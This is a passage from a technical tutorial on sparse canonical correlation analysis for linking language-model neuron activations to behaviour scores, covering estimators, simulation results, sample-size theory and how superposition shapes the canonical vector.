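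The first stage takes the most computation. Its solver, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), breaks the problem into easier steps and cycles through them. Each cycle includes a lasso with pq unknowns, an SVD of a p-by-q matrix and multiplications by Σ̂_x, which has 205 million entries in the running example. A later method by Gao and Ma decomposes a matrix with p + q rows and columns in every cycle. The number of operations this takes grows with the cube of p + q, and is roughly 3 trillion per cycle in the running example. Donnat and Tuzhilina consider the first stage of both methods too slow for most real datasets.

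### Regression on whitened behaviours

With four behaviours, Σ_y is only a 4-by-4 matrix, and 5,000 prompts are plenty to estimate and invert it. Donnat and Tuzhilina build their method, CCAR³, on this asymmetry:

1. Whiten the behaviour table by computing Y₀ = YΣ̂_y^(−1/2). The new columns are uncorrelated with each other and have variance 1.
2. Regress Y₀ on all the neurons by minimising (1/n)‖Y₀ − XB‖² + τ Σ_j ‖B_j‖₂. Row B_j holds neuron j's four coefficients, and the penalty sets whole rows to zero.
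3. Take the SVD of B, and call its leading left and right singular vectors a and b.
4. Rescale them: u = a/√(a′Σ̂_x a) and v = Σ̂_y^(−1/2) b.

The steps work because, when there is one true canonical pair, the regression estimates the matrix rho · u v′Σ_y^(1/2). Each column of this matrix is a multiple of u, so the row for any neuron outside the support of u is all zeros.

This regression does find the suppressor. In the two-neuron example with unlimited data, the algebra gives weights of (1 − τ, −1 + 1.5τ) when the penalty is weak. At τ = 0.2 the weights are (0.8, −0.7), and the weighted sum, 0.8 f1 + 0.1 f2, has a correlation of 0.99 with the behaviour. But once τ reaches 2/3, neuron 2 drops out and the correlation falls back to 0.71. The second stage of CoLaR gives the same results here, because with one behaviour it solves the same lasso.

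ADMM also solves step 2, with less computation per cycle. Each cycle solves a ridge-type regression, shortens every row by a fixed amount (setting rows shorter than that amount to zero), and updates a correction that brings the two results together. When there are more neurons than prompts, the most demanding computation is factorising one n-by-n matrix at the start. After that, each cycle takes on the order of n²q + npq operations, or about 390 million in the running example, and this number grows only linearly with the number of neurons. Step 2 is available as the multi-task lasso in machine-learning libraries such as scikit-learn, so a researcher can run CCAR³ without special software.

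Whitening can amplify noise when two behaviour scores are nearly the same. If two standardised scores correlate at 0.98, whitening stretches their difference about ten times as much as their sum, and the difference may be mostly scoring noise. Donnat and Tuzhilina guard against this in their simulations by shrinking Σ̂_y towards a simpler matrix before inverting it. Another solution is to merge the two scores before whitening.

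The approach breaks down when the behaviour table is wide too, because Σ̂_y then has no reliable inverse. Wu, Rousseau and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity*, deal with that case. Their method, ECCAR, solves

minimise ½‖XBY′/n − I‖² + τ Σ_ij |B_ij|

The matrix XBY′/n has one entry for each pairing of a prompt's activations with a prompt's behaviour. Its target is the identity matrix I, which is 1 where both come from the same prompt and 0 elsewhere. The method does not invert Σ̂_y. A row-sparse version penalises each neuron's whole row of B, as CCAR³ does.

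For thousands of neurons and a handful of behaviours, CCAR³ or row-sparse ECCAR is the sensible default. Both account for correlations among neurons without inverting Σ̂_x. Neither requires discarding any behaviours, and the main optimisation is convex, so the starting point doesn't matter. Penalised matrix decomposition is useful as a quick first look. If its held-out correlation is much lower than CCAR³'s, suppressor neurons are one possible reason.

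### How the estimators compare

Donnat and Tuzhilina simulated data with known canonical vectors and measured the angle between the true and estimated subspaces, averaging over 100 repetitions. In one experiment, they used 500 rows, three canonical pairs and six relevant variables in the wide table, and increased the number of irrelevant variables. In others, they used tables of 1,000 and 30 columns with 20 relevant variables, and varied the number of rows or canonical pairs. The true correlations were 0.75 to 0.9 (high), 0.55 to 0.7 (medium) or 0.35 to 0.5 (low).

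CCAR³ had the smallest error at high and medium correlations, and its lead grew with the number of columns. Wilms and Croux's SAR, which alternates between penalised regressions for u and for v, came closest. It did about as well as CCAR³ when the wide table had few columns, but with 10,000 rows it took about 4,000 seconds, compared with 30 for CCAR³. At low correlations the methods' errors were much closer, and the first stage of CoLaR occasionally did slightly better than CCAR³.

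In Wu and colleagues' simulations, both tables had 400 rows and 200 to 1,000 columns, with two canonical pairs and 5, 10 or 15 relevant variables per table. The true correlations were 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5. Over 25 repetitions, ECCAR remained accurate at 1,000 columns, even with weak correlations, as long as few enough variables were relevant. None of the other methods reached reasonable accuracy with 400 or more columns. With its penalty set by theory, ECCAR was about 1,000 times faster than CoLaR.

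Both papers plot these errors without tabulating them, and there are reasons to discount the rankings somewhat. Donnat and Tuzhilina also co-wrote the ECCAR paper, and each paper's own method ranks first in its comparisons. CoLaR may have been at a disadvantage because its first stage used a theoretical penalty, as cross-validation would have taken too long. In each simulated wide table, only 20 variables correlate with one another and the rest are independent, whereas correlations among neurons can be far more extensive.

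On real data there are no true vectors to compare with, so the papers report held-out correlations. The first three rows of the table below come from Donnat and Tuzhilina, and the last comes from Wu and colleagues.

| Data | Rows | Columns in the two tables | Penalised matrix decomposition | CoLaR | SAR | CCAR³ or ECCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse genes and liver fats | 40 | 120 and 21 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
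| Brain activity and questionnaires | 153 | 229 and 9 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sea temperatures and climate indices | 250 for training | 441 and 6 | 0.42 | not reported | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Gene activity and DNA methylation | 46 | 300 and 500 | 0.26 | not reported | 0.27 | 0.40 |

A better algorithm can't make up for a weak relation and a small sample. In the brain data, which have 153 rows, no estimator in the table found a relation that held in new people, and a version of CCAR³ that selects whole brain regions reached only 0.11.

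Tuning can also matter more than the choice of method. In the methylation data, penalised matrix decomposition scored 0.26 when cross-validation set its penalties and 0.48 when a permutation procedure did. The higher score beats ECCAR's 0.40, although ECCAR had the lower squared error. Wu and colleagues also reran the mouse data, where penalised matrix decomposition scored 0.30 instead of 0.41, and ECCAR and SAR nearly tied at 0.53 and 0.52. With 40 mice, I would not read much into a difference of 0.1.

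The dataset closest in shape to neurons and behaviour has 5,995 measures of brain connectivity and 14 behavioural scores for 106 people, some of them autistic. Wu and colleagues report the mean squared difference between the two weighted sums on held-out people. If both sums have variance 1, this equals 2 − 2 × correlation, so uncorrelated sums score 2. Row-sparse ECCAR had a median of 1.76, compared with 2.19 for ordinary ECCAR, 2.48 for penalised matrix decomposition and 3.17 for SAR. This supports dropping whole rows when one table is narrow. But if the 1.76 is an average over the two pairs they fitted, it is only a little better than the score for uncorrelated sums.

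Wu and colleagues also related language-model embeddings of newsgroup posts to the words in the posts. ECCAR and SAR predicted about equally well, with SAR sometimes slightly ahead, but ECCAR ran 100 to almost 1,000 times faster. That speed lets a researcher tune the penalty more carefully, since tuning means fitting the model hundreds or thousands of times.

### Choosing the penalty

For CCAR³, the search can start from the smallest τ that sets every row of B to zero, which is the largest row length in the table (2/n)X′Y₀. In the two-neuron example, this is 2. Lowering τ in steps adds neurons gradually. The neuron with the strongest individual correlation enters first, and suppressors can enter only later, so CCAR³ behaves much like penalised matrix decomposition at very strong penalties.

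The researcher picks a value along this path by cross-validation, fitting the model on most of the rows, measuring how well the two weighted sums agree on the rest, and repeating this with different rows left out. Witten and colleagues choose the penalties with the highest average correlation on the left-out rows. Donnat and Tuzhilina instead choose the penalties with the smallest squared difference between the sums, a measure that also penalises weights on the wrong scale.

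The winning score is too optimistic, because the researcher picked it as the best of many. Nested cross-validation corrects for this with two loops:

1. Divide the rows into ten outer parts and set one aside.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the other nine parts to choose τ.
3. Refit on all nine parts with that τ, and record the correlation on the part set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, then average the ten correlations.

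With ten inner parts and 30 candidate penalties, this takes 3,010 fits. Whitening, like standardising and removing confounds, has to happen inside the loops.

It is easy to choose penalties on the wrong data, or at least to describe the choice wrongly. Donnat and Tuzhilina divide their climate data into training, validation and test months, but the text says that they chose each penalty on the test set and also evaluated the methods on it. This may be a slip in the wording. If it isn't, the correlations in that row of the table are too high.

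The penalty that predicts best usually keeps too many neurons. The lasso shrinks the weights it keeps as well as removing others, so cross-validation tends to favour a weak penalty that leaves the important weights nearly intact but also keeps irrelevant neurons. One remedy is to use the strongest penalty whose score is within one standard error of the best. It also helps to report the held-out correlation and the number of neurons at every point on the path. Cross-validation could choose 300 neurons both when the curve flattens at twelve and when it is still rising at 2,000, but the two curves lead to very different conclusions.

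### Second and later pairs

With four behaviours there can be up to four canonical pairs. Penalised matrix decomposition finds them one at a time by deflation. After fitting the first pair, it subtracts d·uv′ from X′Y, where d = u′X′Yv, and runs again on what remains. Successive solutions would be orthogonal without penalties, but the penalties remove that guarantee, so the second pair may largely repeat the first.

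Wu and colleagues applied penalised matrix decomposition to data on developing mouse immune cells, with 30 samples, 3,869 genes and 476 short regulatory RNAs. The genes were strongly correlated with each other, and the weighted sums from the first pair correlated with those from the second at more than 0.90. ECCAR and SAR found distinct pairs. A researcher who uses deflation should therefore always check the correlation between the first two weighted sums of x, u₁′x and u₂′x.

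CCAR³ and ECCAR get all the pairs from one matrix B, so they need no deflation. The SVD recovers the subspace that the pairs span, but it can mix the pairs within it. Running ordinary CCA on the few resulting weighted sums separates the pairs again, provided that their correlations differ.

The estimated pairs also share one set of neurons. Suppose the first true pair involves 12 neurons and the second involves 30 others. B then has 42 nonzero rows, and the estimate of u₁ will usually have 42 nonzero weights. If the researcher cares about the sparsity of the first pair, they can borrow the second stage of CoLaR by fixing v₁ and running a lasso of Yv₁ on the neurons.

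To decide how many pairs to keep, Wu and colleagues look for a sharp drop in the singular values of Σ̂_x^(1/2) B̂ Σ̂_y^(1/2), which estimate the canonical correlations. In a simulation with 400 rows, 600 columns per table and five true pairs, these values dropped clearly after the fifth, whereas those of the raw cross-covariance declined smoothly. They also suggest repeatedly shuffling the rows of one table and refitting, then keeping only the pairs whose singular values exceed those from the shuffled data.

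### When neurons are near-duplicates

If several neurons are nearly identical, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, even when all of them belong to the true support. If two identical neurons need a combined weight of 1, the lasso penalty is the same for (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and any other split between nonnegative weights. When the neurons are only almost identical, which one the lasso keeps depends on sampling noise. Fitting it to two halves of the same dataset can then select different neurons but give practically the same predictions.

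An elastic net adds a second penalty, κ Σ_j ‖B_j‖₂², on the squared weights. For the two identical neurons, weights of (1, 0) have a sum of squares of 1, while (0.5, 0.5) gives only 0.5, so the elastic net splits the weight equally between them. The list of selected neurons becomes longer and more stable, and the predictions hardly change. Wu and colleagues suggest this remedy, as well as keeping one representative from each cluster of similar neurons or penalising each cluster as a group. If a representative is used, the results should still list the whole cluster, because the data give no reason to prefer that neuron over the others.

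The squared penalty has a drawback when the behaviour depends on the difference between two correlated neurons, as in the two-neuron example. With κ = 1 and no lasso penalty, the weights become (0.4, −0.2) and the correlation falls from 1 to 0.89. As κ grows, neuron 2's share of the weight shrinks towards zero and the correlation approaches 0.71.

Some software uses that limiting case. *Sparse canonical methods for biological data integration* describes an elastic-net version of CCA that replaces the full calculation with univariate thresholding when there are very many variables, because the full calculation takes too long. Thresholding scores each neuron by its own correlation with the other table, so it misses suppressors, as penalised matrix decomposition does. Before relying on an elastic net for 14,336 neurons, a researcher should check that the software isn't using this shortcut.

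## How many rows are needed to find the right neurons

Statistical theory gives formulas for how many rows are enough to find the right neurons. This number depends far more on how many neurons are in the true support than on how many are in the layer.

The formulas leave a constant factor unspecified. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below set it to 1, so their results are only order-of-magnitude estimates. They use the same layer of p = 14,336 neurons and assume q = 10 behavioural measures, of which s_v = 3 matter, and a canonical correlation of rho = 0.5. Logarithms are natural.

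### The limit for any method

The error here is again the expected squared difference between the estimated and true canonical variables on a new prompt. If both have variance 1, an error of 1 means that they correlate at 0.5, and an error of 0.1 means that they correlate at 0.95. Gao and colleagues prove that the smallest error any method can guarantee is of order

s_u (r + log(ep/s_u)) / (n rho²)

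Here r is the number of canonical pairs, rho is the weakest of their correlations, and e is about 2.718. Statisticians call this the minimax rate because it is the smallest maximum error that any method can achieve across all covariances that fit the model.

The term s_u log(ep/s_u) arises because we don't know in advance which neurons matter. There are about 5 × 10⁶⁴ ways to choose 20 neurons from 14,336. The logarithm of that number is 149, and the term gives a close approximation, 151. The term s_u r covers the r weights still to be estimated for each chosen neuron. The limit for the neuron side does not depend on q or s_v, so adding behaviours does not change it.

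With a support of 20 neurons and one canonical pair, the formula gives an error of 1 at about 690 rows and an error of 0.1 at about 6,900. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (Feng, 2026) gives the rate for a single pair without the r, which would lower 690 to about 600. A difference this small is not meaningful because the formula's constant is unknown.

The number of rows needed grows slowly as irrelevant neurons are added, but much faster as relevant ones are. Reading all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B instead of one would give 458,752 columns, but would raise the number of rows needed only from 690 to about 960. With a support of 2,000 neurons in a single layer, reaching the same error of 1 takes about 32,000 rows.

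A weak correlation also requires more rows, since halving rho quadruples the number needed. Rho here is the correlation with the measured behaviour, so noisy scores reduce it. In the sycophancy audit described earlier, a single answer had a reliability of 0.17 and the mean of 25 answers had 0.84. Averaging 25 answers per prompt would cut the number of prompts needed by a factor of about five, but the model would generate about five times as many answers in total. Averaging therefore makes sense when good prompts are scarcer than computing time.

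### What a fast algorithm needs

The method that reaches the minimax rate tries every possible set of s_u neurons with every possible set of s_v behaviours. Nobody can search 5 × 10⁶⁴ sets. A fast algorithm, in the sense theorists use, is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the data. For their own fast method, CoLaR, Gao and colleagues require

n ≥ C s_u s_v log(p + q) / rho²

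where C is a constant. With 20 neurons and three behaviours, this comes to about 2,300 rows. Once there are enough rows, CoLaR's error is close to the minimax rate.

To see where the product s_u s_v comes from, suppose the neurons are uncorrelated with each other, the behaviours are too, and the nonzero weights on each side are equal. The covariance between a relevant neuron and a relevant behaviour is then rho/√(s_u s_v), or 0.065. The table of sample covariances has 143,360 entries, and their largest errors are of order √(log(p + q)/n). A relevant entry stands out only if 0.065 exceeds those errors, which takes about 2,300 rows. The exhaustive search needs fewer rows because it can add up all 60 relevant entries before comparing them with the noise.

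Gao and colleagues also argue that fast algorithms cannot avoid a condition of this kind. Their argument starts from the planted clique problem. In a group of N people, each pair knows each other with probability 1/2. Someone may also have secretly picked k of them and introduced them all to one another. The task is to tell whether this happened. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast algorithm can do this when k is much smaller than √N.

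The proof turns this puzzle into a sparse CCA problem. It first replaces each yes or no in the table of acquaintances with a random number from one of two distributions. The result looks like pure Gaussian noise unless there is a clique, which slightly increases the variance along a direction that involves only a few columns. Finding that direction is a sparse principal component problem, and a further step converts it into sparse CCA. A fast algorithm that needed far fewer rows than the condition requires would therefore detect hidden cliques. If the belief about cliques is right, every fast estimator with that few rows has an error above 1/300 with probability above 1/4 on some data that fit the model.

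### Why a short behaviour table helps

The clique theorem covers the case where both tables have the same number of columns, at least twice the number of rows, and the supports on the two sides are the same size. A table with only ten behavioural measures is far from meeting these conditions.

A small q limits how many rows the fast condition requires, because the factor s_v can be at most q. In the example s_v is 3, so the condition requires only about three times the 690 rows of the minimax formula. A small q also helps with a circular problem. Finding the relevant neurons requires a good estimate of v, and finding v requires a good estimate of u, which *Beyond the Flat-Spike* (Xu, Wang and Eldar, 2026) calls the bilateral deadlock. With ten behaviours, a researcher could break the deadlock by trying all 120 sets of three.

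Even a sparse regression for one behaviour at a time needs no more rows than the fast condition. If three uncorrelated behaviours have equal weight, each correlates with u′x at 0.5/√3, or 0.29, so a sparse regression for one of them needs about s_u log p/0.29² rows, which is again about 2,300. Regressing all the whitened behaviours together, as Donnat and Tuzhilina do, can pool what the three have in common.

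The comparison with ordinary CCA shows how much the sparsity assumption is worth. Pu, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory for Sample Canonical Direction Alignment in High-Dimensional Spiked CCA*, study ordinary CCA when n exceeds p + q. Let c₁ = p/n and c₂ = q/n. If the squared canonical correlation is below

√(c₁c₂ / ((1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)))

the estimated weights carry essentially no information about the true ones. At 20,000 rows this threshold is 0.036, well below the example's 0.25. But clearing it does not guarantee a good estimate: their formula gives a correlation of only 0.34 between the estimated and true canonical variables. Their theory lets q grow with n, so applying it to ten behaviours is a stretch, though the q terms hardly affect the result here.

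| Rows needed | Support of 20 neurons | Support of 2,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible method, error of 1 | 690 | 32,000 |
| Best possible method, error of 0.1 | 6,900 | 320,000 |
| Condition for CoLaR | 2,300 | 230,000 |
| Ordinary CCA, error of 0.1 | 410,000 | 410,000 |

The sparsity assumption reduces the number of rows needed by a factor of about 60 when 20 neurons matter, but by very little when 2,000 matter, even though 2,000 is only 14% of the layer.

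### Getting the whole support right

*On Support Recovery with Sparse CCA* (Laha and Mukherjee, 2021) studies when a method can recover the exact support with probability approaching 1 as n grows. The analysis treats rho as fixed and lets the supports on both sides grow together. This gives four regimes, shown here for 14,346 columns in total.

| Regime | Support size up to | n = 2,000 | n = 5,000 | n = 50,000 |
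|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: known fast methods work | √(n/log(p + q)) | 14 | 23 | 72 |
| Difficult: a special fast method works in some cases | √n | 45 | 71 | 220 |
| Hard: possible, but probably not with a fast method | n/log(p + q) | 210 | 520 | 5,200 |
| Impossible for any method | no upper limit | above 210 | above 520 | above 5,200 |

The special method for the difficult regime sets small entries of the sample cross-covariance to zero before taking its singular value decomposition. Laha and Mukherjee prove that this works when p + q is of the same order as n and the covariances within each table are known.

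For the hard regime, they use the fact that any method that finds the supports could also tell related tables from unrelated ones. They show that low-degree polynomials in the data fail at this easier task once the supports are larger than about √n. If a conjecture that theorists have applied to several similar problems is true, every fast algorithm also fails. Unlike the planted-clique theorem, this result holds when rho stays fixed as n grows.

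The hard regime applies only when both tables have at least on the order of n columns, so it does not cover ten behaviours. At rho = 0.5, ten behaviours would be enough only with fewer than five rows. For the ten behaviours in the example, CoLaR's condition allows a support of about 435 neurons at 50,000 rows, well above the 220 where the table's hard regime begins.

The last regime does apply, since the limit for the neuron side does not depend on q. The proof takes a vector with equal weights on s_u neurons and swaps one of them for a neuron outside the support. With 210 neurons in the support, there are about three million such swaps, and each changes the data only slightly. With too few rows, no method can tell which of these vectors is the true one.

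At n = 2,000, a vector of length 1 spread evenly over more than roughly 210 neurons should therefore be unrecoverable. With its own constants, the theorem proves that recovery is impossible only beyond about 1,100 neurons for rho = 0.5, so 210 is a warning level rather than a proven limit.

Laha and Mukherjee also find a minimum size for individual weights. To recover the whole support, the smallest nonzero weight must be at least of order

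√(log(p − s_u)/n)

which is 0.069 at 2,000 rows and 0.044 at 5,000. The reason is that the estimated weight of an irrelevant neuron is not exactly zero but has an error of order 1/√n. Among 14,000 irrelevant neurons, the largest error is typically about four times the standard error, and a real weight has to be larger than that to stand out.

If the neurons are uncorrelated, a neuron with a weight of 0.069 accounts for less than 0.5% of the variance of u′x. Missing it therefore hardly affects prediction, and a fitted weight of zero shows only that the true weight is probably small.

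### What correlated neurons do to support recovery

These limits describe what is possible in principle, and correlations among neurons make them harder to approach. To recover the support of u, Laha and Mukherjee's method splits the rows in half. It estimates v and the inverse of Σ_x from the first half, and Σ_xy from the second, then multiplies the three together. Each entry of the product estimates rho times one neuron's weight, so the method keeps every neuron whose entry exceeds a cutoff.

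The guarantee depends on how many nonzero entries each column of Σ_x⁻¹ has. A nonzero entry means that two neurons remain correlated after accounting for all the others. With up to 100 nonzero entries per column, the smallest weight the method is guaranteed to find at 2,000 rows rises about tenfold, from 0.069 to 0.69. The guarantee would then cover a vector with equal weights only if it had at most two neurons.

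Wu and colleagues avoid estimating the inverse, but their guarantee has two demanding conditions. First, the number of rows n must be of order (s_u + s_v) s_u s_v log(p + q), which is about 13,000 in the example. Second, variables inside the support can be only weakly correlated with those outside it. If the variables within each support are uncorrelated, then for each neuron outside the support, the square root of the sum of its squared correlations with the 20 relevant neurons must be below about 0.065. The same limit applies to each of the seven irrelevant behaviours and its correlations with the three relevant ones.

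A single outside neuron that correlates at 0.1 with one relevant neuron violates this. Many behaviour tables would also violate it, because their scores often measure overlapping things. When the conditions hold, the method's estimate contains no false positives, and it finds the whole support if the true weights are also large enough. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work when they fail.

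### When the weights are uneven

Real weights are unlikely to be equal. *Minimax Estimation in Sparse Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2015) allows for weights that shrink gradually towards zero. It replaces the support size with an effective size k, which is roughly the number of neurons whose weights exceed the noise level √((r + log(ep/k))/(n rho²)).

Suppose that 2,000 uncorrelated neurons matter and that their squared weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With 5,000 rows, only about the 17 largest weights exceed the noise level. Those neurons account for 42% of the total squared weight, so even with perfect estimates, their weighted sum would correlate at only 0.65 with the true canonical variable. With 50,000 rows, about 250 weights exceed the noise level, and those neurons account for 75% of the total squared weight.

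A sparse analysis of 5,000 prompts could return 17 correct neurons when the relation involves 2,000. Refitting on subsets of different sizes helps reveal that neurons are missing. If the list keeps growing as prompts are added, its length reflects the amount of data more than the structure of the network.

Uneven weights also make the problem easier for fast algorithms. The largest weights are easy to find first, and they can then help to locate the smaller ones. Xu and colleagues use this in their algorithm, Bilateral Spectral Energy Pursuit (Bi-SEP):

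1. Find the largest entry, ignoring sign, in the table of sample covariances between neurons and behaviours. Start with that neuron and that behaviour.
2. Estimate weights for the selected neurons and behaviours from the leading singular vectors of their part of the table.
3. Use the behaviour weights to score all the neurons, and the neuron weights to score all the behaviours.
4. Select the highest scorers again from the full tables, allowing one more on each side than before. Repeat from step 2 until both sides reach their chosen sizes.

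Because step 4 selects from all the columns each time, a neuron chosen by mistake early on can drop out later.

Let E_u(t) be the share of the total squared weight held by the t largest neuron weights, and E_v(t) the same for behaviours. Leaving out constants, Bi-SEP needs

n ≥ the largest value, over steps t, of (t_u + t_v) log p / (rho² E_u(t_u) E_v(t_v))

where t_u and t_v are the numbers of neurons and behaviours selected at step t. With equal weights, the first step is the bottleneck. One neuron out of 20 holds 1/20 of the squared weight and one behaviour out of three holds 1/3, so the product s_u s_v reappears and the formula gives about 4,600 rows. If the squared neuron weights instead fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the top neuron holds 28%. The bottleneck moves to the last step, and about 880 rows are enough.

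Xu and colleagues show how the number of rows needed grows when both supports have size k and the squared weights fall off as i^(−α), where i is a weight's rank and the decay rate α is α_u in one table and α_v in the other. Ignoring logarithms, the number grows as k to the power 2 − α_u − α_v, but never more slowly than k. Only the sum of the two decay rates matters, so fast enough decay in one table can compensate for slow decay in the other, even if the other's weights are all equal. This is consistent with the planted-clique result, which concerns the worst case.

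With only ten behaviours, the behaviour weights can compensate only to a limited extent. Putting nearly all the weight on one behaviour instead of three equal ones would cut the 4,600 rows to about 1,500. A large support also needs many rows even when its weights are uneven. If 2,000 neurons matter and their squared weights fall off as before, the requirement drops from about 460,000 rows to 77,000, which is still far more than most studies have.

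Bi-SEP's guarantee also assumes that the variables within each table are uncorrelated. The algorithm uses only the covariances between the tables, so, like penalised matrix decomposition, it would miss the suppressor neuron described earlier. It is not ready to use on raw activations, but its main lesson for neurons is that the evenness of the weights matters as well as their number.

### Which assumptions activations break

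The n in every formula counts independent observations. Tokens from the same prompt are far from independent, so n should be close to the number of prompts. Prompts written from a few templates have the same problem, so 5,000 prompts from 50 templates may contain little more information than 50 independent ones.

A variable is sub-Gaussian if extreme values are at least as rare as under some Gaussian distribution. Gao and colleagues' guarantees for CoLaR hold for such variables. Laha and Mukherjee expect their results to change if the variables are not sub-Gaussian, and their analysis of the difficult regime requires exactly Gaussian data.

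Any neuron with bounded values is sub-Gaussian, but the constants can be very large. The rarely active unit described earlier fires on one prompt in a thousand. After the unit is standardised, the narrowest Gaussian that bounds its tails in the standard way has a variance about 72 times the unit's own. In proofs of this kind, the number of rows required grows roughly in proportion to that ratio.

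Feng describes a version of sparse CCA for heavy-tailed data. It subtracts a robust estimate of the centre from each row, divides the row by its length, and computes covariances from the resulting directions. The method suits elliptical distributions, in which every row is a random direction stretched by a fixed matrix and multiplied by a random size. Dividing by length removes the influence of extreme sizes without changing the principal directions.

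Neurons seem to have a different kind of heavy tail. The same rarely active unit has a standardised value of 32 when it fires, while a row of 14,336 standardised neurons has a typical length of about 120. Its firing lengthens the row by only about 3.5%, so after each row is divided by its length, the value stands out from the unit's values in other rows almost as much as before. The method would help with prompts that make the whole layer unusually active, but not with single neurons that fire rarely and strongly.

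Feng's error bound is also too loose to be useful here. It adds the squared sines of the angles between the estimated and true vectors on each side, so a value of 2 means complete failure. If each entry of the whitened cross-covariance has an error of √(log p/n), the bound falls below 1 only after about 37,000 rows. Even that number is too low, because the whitening requires an inverse that does not exist when there are more neurons than prompts.

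The theorems assume that the covariance matrix Σ_x is well-conditioned, meaning that its eigenvalues, which measure the variance of the activations along different directions, stay between two fixed positive limits. If two standardised neurons correlate at 0.98, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1.98 and 0.02, a ratio of 99. According to Gao and colleagues, the bound on CoLaR's prediction error grows with the square of this ratio, which here is almost 10,000, and the bound on the error in the direction of the weights grows with its cube. The prediction error of the exhaustive search doesn't depend on the ratio, but there is evidence that fast algorithms in general cannot avoid this dependence.

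This assumption probably fails badly for MLP neurons. All 14,336 hidden units in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B compute their values from the same 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. The nonlinearity prevents exact linear dependence, but the architecture doesn't prevent the smallest eigenvalues from being close to zero. The worst case may not occur, because a small eigenvalue does the most harm when the true weights depend on the corresponding direction.

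If two canonical correlations are equal, any rotation of the two pairs fits equally well, so neither pair has a well-defined support. Laha and Mukherjee therefore require a minimum gap between successive correlations. Gao, Ma and colleagues require only a gap between the pairs of interest and the rest, because they estimate the leading pairs together.

Behaviour tables can easily produce nearly equal canonical correlations, for example when refusal and answer length depend on different neurons to a similar degree. With 2,000 rows, the standard error of a correlation of 0.5 is about 0.017, so correlations of 0.50 and 0.48 are practically indistinguishable. Reporting one combined support for both pairs is safer.

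### Measuring the requirement on real activations

With so many violations, the formulas are better at showing how the requirement changes than at giving its value. A researcher can estimate the value directly by planting a known relation in the real activation table:

1. Choose 20 neurons at random, give them equal weights, and scale the weighted sum u′x to variance 1.
2. Create a synthetic behaviour score equal to 0.5 · u′x plus noise with variance 0.75. Its correlation with u′x is then 0.5.
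3. Add it, with fresh noise, to a behaviour table whose other columns have been shuffled between prompts.
4. Run the whole analysis on 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 prompts, and count how many of the 20 neurons it finds and how many false ones it adds.
5. Repeat with other random choices, with larger supports and with uneven weights.

The activations keep their real tails and correlations, so the results include the constants that the theory leaves out. Choosing the planted neurons from a cluster of near-duplicates gives a harder test than choosing them at random. If prompts share templates, the synthetic noise should also include a component shared by prompts from the same template, since fully independent noise would make the task too easy.

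## What superposition does to the canonical vector

The number of prompts an analysis needs depends on the support size and rho. Both depend on how the network stores the features behind the behaviour, and a simple linear model of the activations gives formulas for them.

### The canonical vector for one feature

Suppose a layer of p neurons represents m features, whose values on a prompt are f_1 to f_m. Feature i has a direction w_i, a list of p numbers that gives its strength on each neuron. If W is the p-by-m matrix with these directions as its columns, the activations are

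x = Wf + ε

Here ε is noise, independent across neurons, with variance σ² on each. The features are uncorrelated, and their variances d_1 to d_m form the diagonal of a matrix D. The researcher has one behavioural measure, which follows feature j apart from some independent noise e:

y = f_j + e

All these quantities have mean zero. With one behavioural measure, CCA is regression, so u is proportional to Σ_x⁻¹Σ_xy. Under the model,

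Σ_x = WDW′ + σ²I and Σ_xy = d_j w_j

The other features drop out of Σ_xy because they are uncorrelated with y. The canonical vector is therefore

u ∝ (WDW′ + σ²I)⁻¹ w_j

The squared canonical correlation is Σ_xy′Σ_x⁻¹Σ_xy divided by the variance of y, which gives

rho² = reliability of y × d_j w_j′(WDW′ + σ²I)⁻¹ w_j

where the reliability is d_j divided by the variance of y. This rho is the linear ceiling, the highest correlation with the behaviour that any weighted sum of all the neurons can reach with unlimited data. The examples below use a perfectly reliable score, so that the ceiling depends only on the network and the prompts.

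The inverse is easier to understand with feature j separated from everything else. Let N be the covariance of the activations without feature j, so that it contains only the other features and the noise. Then u is also proportional to N⁻¹w_j, and

squared ceiling = s / (1 + s), where s = d_j w_j′N⁻¹w_j

The quantity s is a signal-to-noise ratio. The weight vector is the feature's own direction, tilted away from directions in which the other features vary strongly.

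### Four ways to store features

If every feature has its own neuron, W is the identity matrix and Σ_x is diagonal. The canonical vector then has one nonzero weight, and the squared ceiling is d_j/(d_j + σ²). With feature variance d_j = 1 and noise variance σ² = 0.01, the ceiling is 0.995.

Rotating this code doesn't change the ceiling, but the formula then gives u ∝ w_j, so u has as many nonzero weights as the direction w_j, possibly one for every neuron.

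Now suppose that there are twice as many features as neurons and each neuron carries two of them. Neuron 1 might carry f_1 − f_2. The neurons are still uncorrelated with each other, so a behaviour that follows f_1 still needs only one weight. But half the variance of that neuron comes from the other feature, which lowers the ceiling on the correlation to 0.71. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives the general rule that a neuron that mixes k features equally has a correlation of 1/√k with each of them.

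The same number of features could instead spread over all the neurons. If their directions are evenly packed, the ceiling is again 0.71, but u has p nonzero weights.

| How the layer stores its features | Features | Neurons with nonzero weight | Ceiling without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per neuron | p | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated | p | up to p | 1 |
| Two features per neuron | 2p | 1 | 0.71 |
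| Evenly packed, spread over all neurons | 2p | p | 0.71 |

### Why the squared ceiling averages p/m

Without noise, the squared ceilings of all m features add up to

Σ_j d_j w_j′(WDW′)⁻¹w_j = trace[(WDW′)⁻¹WDW′] = p

because the matrix in the brackets is the p-by-p identity. This requires only that the activations vary in all p directions. The m features therefore share a fixed total of p, and their average squared ceiling is p/m, whatever their directions and variances. Noise can only lower it.

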